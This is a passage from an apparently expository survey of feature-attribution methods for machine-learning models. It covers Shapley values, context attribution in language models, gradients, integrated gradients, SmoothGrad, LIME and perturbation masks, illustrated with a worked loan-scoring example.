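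The Shapley value averages over these cases. Its original purpose in game theory was to divide the winnings of a team among the players. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built the widely used explanation method SHAP on it. For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the probability that, in a random ordering of all the features, exactly those in S come before j. The Shapley value is thus the average change in the output when feature j becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. Each of the two defaults gets half the responsibility. The values for all the features add up to the difference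 between the prediction and the average prediction.

To calculate v(S), the analyst still has to choose a replacement for the unknown features. If the analyst draws their values independently of the known ones, a feature's Shapley value in a linear model is its weight times the difference you get by subtracting its average from its value, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes. For the loan applicant this gives (−2, 0, 0.5), the same as occlusion.

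Conditional replacement gives different values. Given a rent of −0.9, the expected income is −0.81 and the expected score is −1.62. If rent is revealed before income, rent gets −1.62 and income gets the remaining −0.38. If income is revealed first, it gets −2 and rent gets 0. Each case occurs in half of the orderings, so the values are (−1.19, −0.81, 0.5). Both sets of values add up to the applicant's score of −1.5, but conditional replacement assigns more than half of it to a feature that the model ignores.

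With many features, analysts have to estimate Shapley values. They can draw random orderings, make the features known one by one in each, and average each feature's changes to the prediction. In the conditional calculation, income contributes either −2 or −0.38, depending on the ordering, so 100 random orderings give a standard error of about 0.08.

Another way, called KernelSHAP, uses weighted regression. It gives each feature a coefficient bᵢ and chooses the coefficients that minimise

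Σ π(S) · [ v(∅) + Σ bᵢ − v(S) ]²,

where the outer sum runs over subsets of features and the inner sum over the features in S. The coefficients must add up exactly to the difference between the full prediction and v(∅), the average prediction. With the weight π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)], where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size, the best coefficients are the Shapley values. The loan model has six subsets that are neither empty nor complete, all with a weight of 1/3, and the regression again gives (−1.19, −0.81, 0.5). For larger models, the analyst fits the regression to a sample of subsets.

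### Should rent get any credit?

Researchers disagree about whether the −0.81 for rent is a mistake, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the two positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that conditional values confuse association with causation, and recommend independent replacement in almost all cases. On this view, rent should get 0, because changing the applicant's rent would not change the score. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because independent replacement tests the model on combinations of features that the data never contain.

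Independent replacement can go wrong, as it did with the Boston houses. For one house with a market value of 8.8, the regression predicted 6.0, yet SHAP gave the tax rate a value of 448. Borgonovo and colleagues traced this to the artificial houses used in the calculation. The model predicted a price of −1,000 for one of them.

In *Explaining by Removing*, a longer version of their paper, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue that conditional replacement is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. It makes v(S) the output that someone who knew only the features in S should expect. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, Lundberg and Lee also used a conditional definition when they introduced SHAP.

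Independent replacement is more common in practice, and *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most popular software packages use it. It needs no model of how the features depend on one another, whereas the conditional distribution is typically unknown and has to be estimated. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates it with models pretrained for tabular data. Independent replacement may also be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that draws each missing feature separately.

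Independent replacement describes how the model's formula responds to its inputs. The refused applicant should get this version, because it would be false to tell them that their rent counted against them. Conditional replacement describes what each feature reveals about the output, which can help a regulator who suspects that a model treats groups differently through proxies.

Dorador pursues this second aim with a measure called systemic importance, which shuffles one feature and moves correlated features along with it. Race had a systemic importance of 1.11% in a model that predicted mortgage applicants' debt-to-income ratios without using race. Dorador concludes that the model relies on race indirectly, but the figure shows only that the predictions are related to race. The same calculation would give rent about 39% of the total importance in the loan model, where no applicant's rent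 has any effect on the score.

### Removing passages from a prompt

People often give a language model several documents along with a question and want to know which of them the answer came from. Removing a passage is easier than removing a feature from a table, because a language model accepts text of varying length and the analyst can delete the passage. The usual measure of a passage's influence is how much its deletion changes the log-probability of the original answer, where the log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that exact wording. Testing each passage takes one run of the model, so the method needs a lot of computation when there are thousands of passages or when the analyst wants a score for every word.

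*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta et al., 2026) presents a method that needs no more runs for a long prompt than for a short one. The method gives each passage a weight from 0 (fully present) to 1 (hidden), which controls how much the model's attention mechanism can draw on it. The log-probability is then a smooth function of these weights, and a Taylor polynomial built from the function's derivatives at the full prompt approximates the effect of hiding any one passage.

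Calculating all the higher derivatives separately would take too much computation. Liaw and colleagues instead calculate how the gradient changes when all the weights move together in a random direction. Each calculation, called a sketch, provides information about every passage at once, and they average several sketches to get the estimates. The guarantee on the estimates' accuracy holds only if the higher-order terms of the polynomial shrink quickly enough.

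Liaw and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, using 12 short passages and a question that could be answered only from the seventh. Hiding that passage reduced the log-probability the most. They calculated its effect exactly and estimated the effects of the other 11 in 128 trials. Each trial used eight sketches, and they dropped the highest and lowest values and averaged the other six. The estimates varied less than those from an earlier type of sketch, and the terms of the polynomial shrank over the four orders they measured. They call these experiments "extremely minimal" and acknowledge that with 12 passages it may be faster to remove each one in turn. The evidence for an advantage on long prompts is so far mathematical.

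The scores are just as hard to interpret when they are calculated faster. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that the log-probability can fall sharply even when the model would still give the same answer in different words. A low score can also mislead, because the model may have learned the same information in training.

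Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this second problem by training three open models further on cybersecurity documents. They then gave the models questions with six passages each, three from those documents and three from documents not used in that training. For four attribution methods, the passage rankings before and after the extra training had an agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used the attribution scores to identify which passages the model had already learned, the best result was 0.52, where guessing would give 0.5.

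Trinh and colleagues regard the changed rankings as a failure of the methods. But if the scores are meant to measure what the answer depended on, a passage that repeats what the model has already learned should get a low score, just as income does on retraining when rent can replace it. The low score does not mean that the passage fails to support the answer.

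## Sensitivity analysis: measuring the response to small changes

Sensitivity analysis measures how fast a model's output changes when a feature moves slightly. It leaves the input almost as it is, whereas removing a feature is a large change that can easily produce inputs unlike any the model has seen. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives sensitivity analysis as a common example of a post-hoc explanation.

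### The gradient

The gradient lists these rates of change, one for each feature:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x1, ∂f/∂x2, …, ∂f/∂xd).

Each entry of the gradient is the change in the output per unit change in one feature while the others stay fixed. For the loan score, 2·x1 + x3, the gradient is (2, 0, 1) for every applicant.

Suppose the bank also puts the score through a sigmoid and treats the result as the probability that the applicant is a good risk. The refused applicant, at (−1, −0.9, 0.5), has a score of −1.5 and a probability of 0.182. The slope of the sigmoid at that point is 0.182 × (1 − 0.182) = 0.149. Multiplying this by the slopes of the score gives the gradient of the probability, (0.298, 0, 0.149).

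The same calculation works for neural networks on a larger scale. A network is a long chain of simple operations, and by the chain rule of calculus, the slope of the whole chain is the product of the slopes of its links. A backward pass multiplies these slopes from the output back to the input, which gives the rate of change for every feature at once. Changing the features one at a time would take a separate run for each, or more than 150,000 runs for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

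The gradient is accurate only for small changes. It predicts that raising the applicant's income by 0.1 standard deviations will raise the probability by 0.030, and the true rise is 0.032. For an increase of one standard deviation, it predicts a rise of 0.298, but the true rise is 0.440. The gradient also depends on units. If one standard deviation of income is 20,000 dollars, the same gradient is 0.000015 per dollar. Some models have no useful gradient. The output of a random forest, for example, is flat almost everywhere and jumps where its trees split.

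For image classifiers, researchers usually display the gradient as a picture, called a gradient map or saliency map, in which brighter pixels have larger gradients. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that using the gradient's absolute value gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark background have gradients of opposite sign. They also capped the largest values, because a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black.

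### Sensitivity across all applicants

"Sensitivity analysis" can also mean a global method based on variance. The first-order Sobol index of feature j, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is

Sⱼ = Var(E[f(x) | xⱼ]) / Var(f(x)),

the share of the output's variance that feature j explains on its own. The loan score has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so the index is 0.8 for income and 0.2 for length of record. Rent has an index of 0 if the features vary independently, as the standard theory assumes. In the bank's real data, rent's index would be 0.65, because rent predicts income, and the three indices would add up to 1.65.

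A gradient is computed for one applicant, while a Sobol index is computed over a whole population and depends on how much each feature varies in it. If the score rises steeply with a feature that is nearly the same for every applicant, that feature has a large gradient but a Sobol index close to zero. Sobol indices also have no sign, so they cannot show whether a feature raises or lowers the score.

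### Saturation

Another applicant, at (−4, −3.6, 0.5), has a very low income, a score of −7.5 and a probability of 0.0006. The gradient on income is only about 0.001, yet setting income to the average would raise the probability to 0.62. The sigmoid is almost flat at −7.5, so a slightly higher income would hardly help this applicant. The gradient measures that small effect correctly, but it is misleading as an explanation of why the probability is so low, a problem researchers call saturation.

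Explaining the score instead of the probability solves the problem here, because the score's gradient on income is 2 everywhere. This does not always work, because the response to an input can flatten inside the network, before the final score is computed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though the output is higher there than at x = 0.

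*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) raises the same objection to gradients for language models, and its method adds second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes. Second derivatives alone would help little in these examples. They are also zero in the ReLU example, and for the applicant with the very low income, the effect of an average income estimated from first and second derivatives is 0.02, far below the true 0.62.

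### Integrated gradients

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which turns a rate of change into a contribution and removes the dependence on units. For the refused applicant's score, it gives (−2, 0, 0.5), the same as occlusion. For the probability, it gives (−0.298, 0, 0.075), which adds up to −0.224. But the applicant's probability is 0.318 lower than the average applicant's 0.5, so the contributions don't account for the whole difference. This is because gradient times input uses only the slope at the refused applicant, and the sigmoid is steeper near the average applicant.

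Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα.

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With the average applicant as the baseline, the gradient on income falls from 0.5 to 0.298 along the line and averages 0.423. The applicant's income is 1 below the baseline, so the attribution to income is −0.423. The full result is (−0.423, 0, +0.106), which adds up to −0.318 as it should. For the applicant with the very low income, the method gives (−0.533, 0, +0.033), so the flat part of the sigmoid no longer hides the effect of income.

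In practice, analysts replace the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With 4 points, the refused applicant's income gets −0.397, and with 20 points it gets −0.418. One point gives −0.298, the same result as gradient times input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that this method is called attribution patching when researchers apply it to components inside a network. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the correct total and using more points if they don't.

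The researchers also used the method to find faults in models. A model that classified questions by the type of answer they needed had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry model, atoms of the same molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. This helped the researchers find a flaw in the network's design.

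### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues did not think experiments could settle which attribution method was best, because an odd result might come from the model, the altered inputs or the method. They chose instead to state properties that a good method should have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
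- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.
- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- Symmetry: two features that play the same role in the function, and have the same values in the input and in the baseline, get equal attributions.

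Plain gradients fail the sensitivity axiom because of saturation. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network using its own rules instead of the chain rule, fails implementation invariance. Integrated gradients satisfy all six axioms.

The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind with these properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the earlier uniqueness claims. It proves four new uniqueness results, each from a different set of axioms. One set combines linearity, completeness and dummy with a stronger requirement called symmetric monotonicity.

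The axioms do not rule out every reasonable alternative. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half, because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

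### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline can change the sign of an attribution. The refused applicant's income lowered the probability by 0.423 when the baseline was the average applicant, and raised it by 0.182 when the baseline was the applicant at (−4, −3.6, 0.5). Both figures are correct, but only the first helps to explain a refusal.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. For the loan model, which applicant fits this advice depends on whether the output is the score or the probability. The average applicant has a score of exactly 0, but the bank would almost certainly refuse an applicant whose probability is near zero.

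A pixel that matches the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, so with a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients cannot highlight a black object even if the model recognised it by its colour. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that other fixed baselines have the same problem with regions that resemble them. Expected gradients reduce the problem by averaging over many baselines drawn from the data.

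The choice of baseline is harder for text, because there is no obvious blank word. Language models convert each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers four baselines for the model RoBERTa: an embedding of zeros, the average embedding, the embedding of the special token for hidden words, and the embedding of the padding token. Sundararajan and colleagues found that zeros worked well, and they explain that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

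An embedding of zeros does not represent any word in the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires attributions to be defined using altered inputs of a kind the model was trained on. Replacing a word with a mask token meets this requirement for a model trained to fill in hidden words, but most language models are trained to predict the next token and have no such replacement.

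### Changes that work together

Kim and Doshi-Velez gave their audience a quiz about a bookseller whose profit is the price of a book times the number sold times the exchange rate. From one year to the next, these factors rise from 4, 1 and 3 to 5, 2 and 4, so the profit rises from 12 to 40, an increase of 28. Changing only the price adds 3, changing only the number sold adds 12 and changing only the exchange rate adds 4. These add up to 19, and Kim and Doshi-Velez asked where the other 9 came from.

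The missing 9 comes from interaction, because each rise has a larger effect when the other factors have also risen. The three pairs of changes add 3, 1 and 4, and all three changes together add another 1. The first-year gradient is (3, 12, 4), so it also accounts for only 19. The second-year gradient is (8, 20, 10), which would give 38.

Integrated gradients give 5.33, 15.83 and 6.83, which add up to 28. In this example they divide each interaction equally among the features involved, as Shapley values do. But the three numbers do not show that there was an interaction. To detect one, an analyst has to change features together, and even for pairs alone, 100 features require 4,950 tests.

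### Noisy maps and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs often look grainy, with bright pixels scattered outside the object. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the gradient fluctuates over very short distances. They added a little noise to an image, too little for a person to see, and the gradient for one pixel changed considerably on the way from the original to the noisy copy. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many noisy copies:

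SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ),

where each εᵢ is random noise from a normal distribution. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and there was little visible improvement beyond 50 copies.

Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad consistently gave more coherent maps than plain gradients or integrated gradients in a random sample of 200 images. This is evidence that the maps are easier to read, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case averaging would hide pixels that matter.

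The added noise can also cause errors by pushing some pixels outside the range of valid values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that these invalid samples make up as much as 12.6% of a SmoothGrad map. SmoothGrad also does not solve saturation. For the applicant with the very low income, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each feature raises the average gradient on income only from 0.001 to 0.002.

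### LIME: a slope over a wider neighbourhood

Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME) also measure a slope, but they need only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which usually works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make altered copies by removing random sets of parts.
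3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy z the weight exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Choose a small number of parts with the lasso and fit a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs. The coefficients are the explanation.

KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression with different weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was right 94% of the time, but it relied partly on the word "Posting". This word has nothing to do with religion, but it appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

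For a table of numbers, an analyst can draw artificial applicants from a normal distribution around the real one. With enough draws, the fitted slope equals the average gradient over that distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma. This version of LIME and SmoothGrad therefore converge on the same answer. The answer depends on how widely the analyst spreads the draws, as the applicant with the very low income shows:

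| Standard deviation of the draws | Slope of the probability with income |
|---|---|
| 0 (the gradient) | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.049 |

The explanation becomes almost fifty times larger, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. Sundararajan and colleagues object to LIME on similar grounds, because its neighbourhood may not extend beyond the flat part of the function.

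Random sampling adds further instability. With 100 draws and a standard deviation of 1, the estimated slope for rent typically differs from its true value of 0 by about 0.002, almost a quarter of the slope for income. A second run will give a different figure, possibly with the opposite sign. With 5,000 draws, the typical error falls to 0.0003. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies get little weight, but the analyst still needs enough nearby copies.

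Using 5,000 altered copies of the input, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining an image classifier's prediction took about 10 minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a linear explanation may be unfaithful if the model curves sharply near the input, and suggest reporting how well the regression fits the model's outputs. The explanation also depends on which parts of the input are varied. If a model recognises old photographs by their sepia tint, removing patches will not reveal this.

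### Gradients that change when no prediction does

When a model has several classes, a disadvantage of explaining a score instead of a probability is that the score's gradient can be almost anything without affecting the probabilities. Such a model usually computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can be any function of the input, whose gradient is then added to the gradient of every score.

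The loan model illustrates this if it has two scores, 2·x1 + x3 for granting the loan and 0 for refusing it. The softmax then gives the same probabilities as the sigmoid. If an engineer adds 5·x2 to both scores, every probability stays the same, but the gradient of the score for granting becomes (2, 5, 1), so rent looks like the most important feature. Integrated gradients computed on this score have the same problem, and would give the refused applicant's rent an attribution of −4.5. The gradient of the difference between the two scores is still (2, 0, 1), and the gradients of the probability and the loss do not change either.

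Those gradients can mislead. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a tiny, rapid ripple can change a gradient greatly while barely changing the output. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000·x2) to the loan score never moves it by more than 0.001, but the gradient on rent then swings between −10 and 10. Integrated gradients attribute at most 0.001 to rent in this case, because their attributions depend on the total change along the line.

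Gradient maps often outline the right object, which is surprising if the gradients of class scores can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a class score also acts as a rough model of what images of that class look like. If so, the map may show what makes an image typical of its class, which can differ from what led the classifier to choose that class over others.

To test the idea, they trained image classifiers in ways that strengthened or weakened this hidden image model. They then used each classifier's gradients to pick out unimportant pixels, replaced those pixels and measured the accuracy that remained. Gradients from the classifiers with a strengthened image model did best, and even identified the unimportant pixels of an ordinary classifier better than its own gradients did. These classifiers were less accurate, though, at 72.2% and 76.6% against 78.0% for the ordinary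 one.

The experiment supports the hypothesis but does not show that it explains every gradient map. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using the gradients of class scores for explanation at all. A less drastic precaution is to explain a probability or the difference between two scores. Analysts can also compare maps from trained and randomised networks, which a later section covers.

### Evidence from language models

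The gradient for a token is a list of numbers, one for each number in its embedding, so analysts have to reduce it to a single figure. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces answers to passages in long prompts, adds up the absolute values for every token in a passage and finds the results noisy. *ABLE* (2026) applies gradient times input to a whole token by multiplying the gradient by the embedding, number by number, and adding up the products. Neither figure describes an edit that a user could make, because a slightly altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word.

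Gradients help to find the tokens that matter to a model's prediction. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested gradient methods on six open models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, using one dataset of English passages and one of German-to-English translations. They zeroed the 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. For every gradient method, model and dataset, zeroing these tokens caused a larger fall than zeroing randomly chosen ones.

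Integrated gradients did clearly worse than gradient times input in 6 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, clearly better in 1 and about the same in 5. Liu and colleagues introduced two methods that do not use the correct token and instead measure how strongly each input token affects the model's whole range of predictions or its confidence. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the better of these two methods significantly outperformed the best older method.

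Other recent work favours integrated gradients. *GrAInS* (2025) found them more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad, for language models and for models that also process images. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared three gradient methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is larger than any model Liu and colleagues used. It gave a method a higher total score if masking the method's top-ranked tokens harmed the model's performance and keeping those tokens preserved it.

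| Method | Factual recall (Known 1000) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2.0) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |

The conflicting results may come from differences in the models, the tasks or the way the researchers removed tokens. The number of points on the path may also matter. Liu and colleagues used 20, but Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for their translation model. The path itself may matter too, because integrated gradients usually weaken all the tokens together, while Liu and colleagues removed at most a fifth of them.

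The tests also have weaknesses. In some of them, an attribution score sets the probability of keeping a token. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text, and may look more faithful for that reason alone. Across several languages, *ICE* (2026) compared gradients with attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each earlier token. The results depended on how the researchers removed tokens. The better method also varied. Gradients scored 73.4% and attention 59.6% for one model in French, while attention scored 82.7% and gradients 80.4% for another in German.

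LRP can also outperform gradients, even though it does not satisfy implementation invariance. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which a language model had made a mistake. Altering the tokens that LRP ranked highest corrected the mistake every time, but altering those that the gradient ranked highest sometimes did not. Gradient scores were also less concentrated on particular tokens in the prompt.

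Estimates of how much computation gradients add differ. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes the extra computation and memory as significant. Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass on one example and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass, which was short because they did not compute gradients for the model's parameters. Integrated gradients multiplies the computation by the number of points.

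When a model writes out its reasoning, the early steps depend on the prompt and the conclusion depends on those steps. The gradient of the conclusion is computed with the reasoning already written held fixed, so a fact in the prompt can get a low score even if the reasoning depended on it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links each generated token to the prompt and to earlier generated tokens, and follows influence along these links. Adding the links to five attribution methods improved faithfulness in all 40 tests on two sets of questions, by an average of 11%.

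## Optimisation: searching for the part of the input that carries the result

Optimisation searches for a small part of the input that produces the result by itself, or whose removal destroys the result. The search adjusts a mask, whose weights run from 1 (kept) to 0 (replaced by a baseline). Most methods look for the mask that minimises a total of the form

(shortfall from the desired output) + λ · (size of the mask) + μ · (irregularity of its shape).

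The numbers λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. Without a penalty on size, keeping the whole input would often give the best total. The penalty on shape is mainly for images, where it discourages selecting scattered pixels. Here, the important part of the input means the part with the best total. The same search can run over a network's components, which a later section covers.

### A mask for the refused applicant

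For the applicant at (−1, −0.9, 0.5), with 0 standing for absence, the masked score is −2·m1 + 0.5·m3. To find what carries the refusal, the analyst looks for a small mask that keeps the score low, and so minimises

−2·m1 + 0.5·m3 + λ·(m1 + m2 + m3).

Income contributes (λ − 2)·m1 to this total, rent λ·m2 and length of record (λ + 0.5)·m3. For any positive λ, keeping rent or length of record makes the total worse, so both get a weight of 0. Income gets a weight of 1 if λ is below 2 and 0 if it is above. The explanation therefore contains either income alone or nothing, depending on the λ the analyst chose.

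The search does not show that length of record helped the applicant, whatever the value of λ. It gives length of record the same weight as rent, which the model ignores, whereas occlusion gave them 0.5 and 0. The analyst would need a second search for what supports granting the loan, which keeps length of record as long as λ is below 0.5.

A mask can also omit other features that would give the same result. Suppose the bank's score were x1 + x2 + x3. The applicant would then score −1.4, and the analyst might look for the fewest features that keep the score below 0. Income alone gives −1 and rent alone gives −0.9, so either is enough for a refusal. A search that returns only income is correct, but a reader could wrongly conclude that rent did not matter.

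Searching for what to delete gives another answer. Deleting income alone leaves the score at −0.4 and deleting rent alone leaves it at −0.5, so the analyst has to delete both to overturn the refusal. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, call the two kinds of answer the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region. In a photograph of seals, part of one seal's face was enough to make a classifier more than 90% confident. The smallest destroying region was much larger, because it had to remove all the evidence for seals.

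### Meaningful perturbations

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, developed a widely used version for image classifiers. To find a small region whose deletion stops the classifier from recognising an object, they proceed as follows:

1. Choose the class to explain and a way to delete parts of the image. They tried an average colour, random noise and heavy blur, and mostly used blur.
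2. Make a coarse mask of 28 by 28 weights and enlarge it to the size of the image. The starting mask deletes a circle in the centre, just large enough to cut the class probability by 99%.
3. Blur the image wherever the mask is low, run the classifier and read off the probability of the class.
4. Add a penalty for the amount of image deleted and another for sharp differences between neighbouring weights.
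5. Use a backward pass to find how the total depends on each mask weight, and move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 300 times, shifting the image by a few random pixels each time.

The total is

λ1 · Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ2 · Σ |∇m(u)|^β + E[f_c(blurred image)],

where m(u) is the mask's weight at pixel u, ∇m(u) is the difference between that weight and its neighbours, f_c is the probability of the class and E is an average over the random shifts. Fong and Vedaldi set λ1 to 0.0001, λ2 to 0.01 and β to 3.

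Anyone can check the resulting mask by applying it to the image. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon by hand reduced the probability of that label more than blurring the jar. Fong and Vedaldi looked at some training images for this class and found more spoons than jars. In a picture of a truck, another explanation method highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

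### Masks that exploit the model

Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, in which tiny and often invisible changes alter the prediction. A mask can make such changes. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's tests, the mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it created sharp edges in the sky instead of deleting the pole that the classifier had recognised. Dabkowski and Gal produced a mask whose effect on a photograph was almost invisible, yet the classifier no longer recognised the tabby cat in it. Such masks reveal a weakness of the classifier, but they don't show which part of the picture it normally uses.

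Fong and Vedaldi's coarse grid, smoothness penalty and random shifts make these tricks harder. To check that these measures worked, they simplified the masks into plain shapes and applied them to 5,000 images with all three kinds of deletion. The probability fell quickly each time, even with the average colour and the noise, which the search had not used. This suggests that most of the masks covered regions that matter and did not exploit a quirk of the blur.

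The replacement itself can affect the output, as the black square can in occlusion. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a plain green patch may look like grass and raise the probability of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes.

### Fixing the size of the mask

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the earlier method adds up quantities with no common unit. Different values of λ produce different masks, with no clear way to compare them. Fong et al. therefore fix the mask's area in advance, for example at 5% of the image, and look for the smooth mask of that area with the highest class score. They repeat the search for areas of up to 80% and report the smallest mask that reaches a chosen score, such as that of the intact image.

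To control the area, they sort the mask's weights and penalise any difference from a list of zeros followed by the right number of ones. They also have to choose the strength of this penalty, but they set it so high that its exact value hardly matters.

If the search has found the best mask of each size, the result also shows that no smaller smooth mask would be enough. Gradient descent can't guarantee that it finds the best masks, because it may settle on one that is better only than similar masks.

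For the loan applicant, the best one-feature mask keeps income and gives a score of −2. Adding rent leaves the score at −2, and adding length of record brings it back to −1.5. Income alone therefore supports refusal more strongly than the full record does. Similarly, about 15% of a porcupine photograph scored higher than the whole image. For 98.45% of the test images, though, larger masks scored at least as high as smaller ones until the score matched that of the intact image.

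### Networks trained to output masks

Searching for a mask separately for each image takes hundreds of classifier runs. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a second network on 250,000 images to produce the mask in one pass, at more than 100 images per second. They trained it to produce masks that let the classifier recognise the object from what the mask keeps, but not from what it leaves out.

At first the network always masked the most prominent object, whichever class they asked about. They corrected this by asking, 30% of the time, about a class that was not in the image, for which the correct mask was empty. They also varied the replacement at random between blur and noisy colour so that the network could not adapt to just one. A masking network can still learn adversarial masks in theory, but they argue that tricks that work across all images are harder to find than tricks that work on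 a single image.

A classifier trained only on whole images may respond unpredictably to masked ones. Learning to explain (L2X), a method Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this by training two new networks together. The selector picks a fixed number of features, and the predictor must give the right answer from those features alone.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a serious flaw in this arrangement. The selector can compute the answer itself and encode it in its choice of features. In the loan example, it could reveal rent for every applicant the bank refuses and length of record for everyone else. The predictor would then get every answer right from which column was visible. Rent would appear to explain every refusal, even though the bank's model ignores it.

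Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the flaw on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by letting L2X select a single pixel per image. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits because the pixel's position encoded the digit that the selector had recognised. They then trained an independent evaluator on images with randomly hidden pixels, so it could not learn the selector's code. From the same single pixels, it identified only 11.4% of the digits, about as many as by guessing.

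Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks as well, so the selector has to choose features that are informative in themselves. The table also includes INVASE, another method that trains the two networks together.

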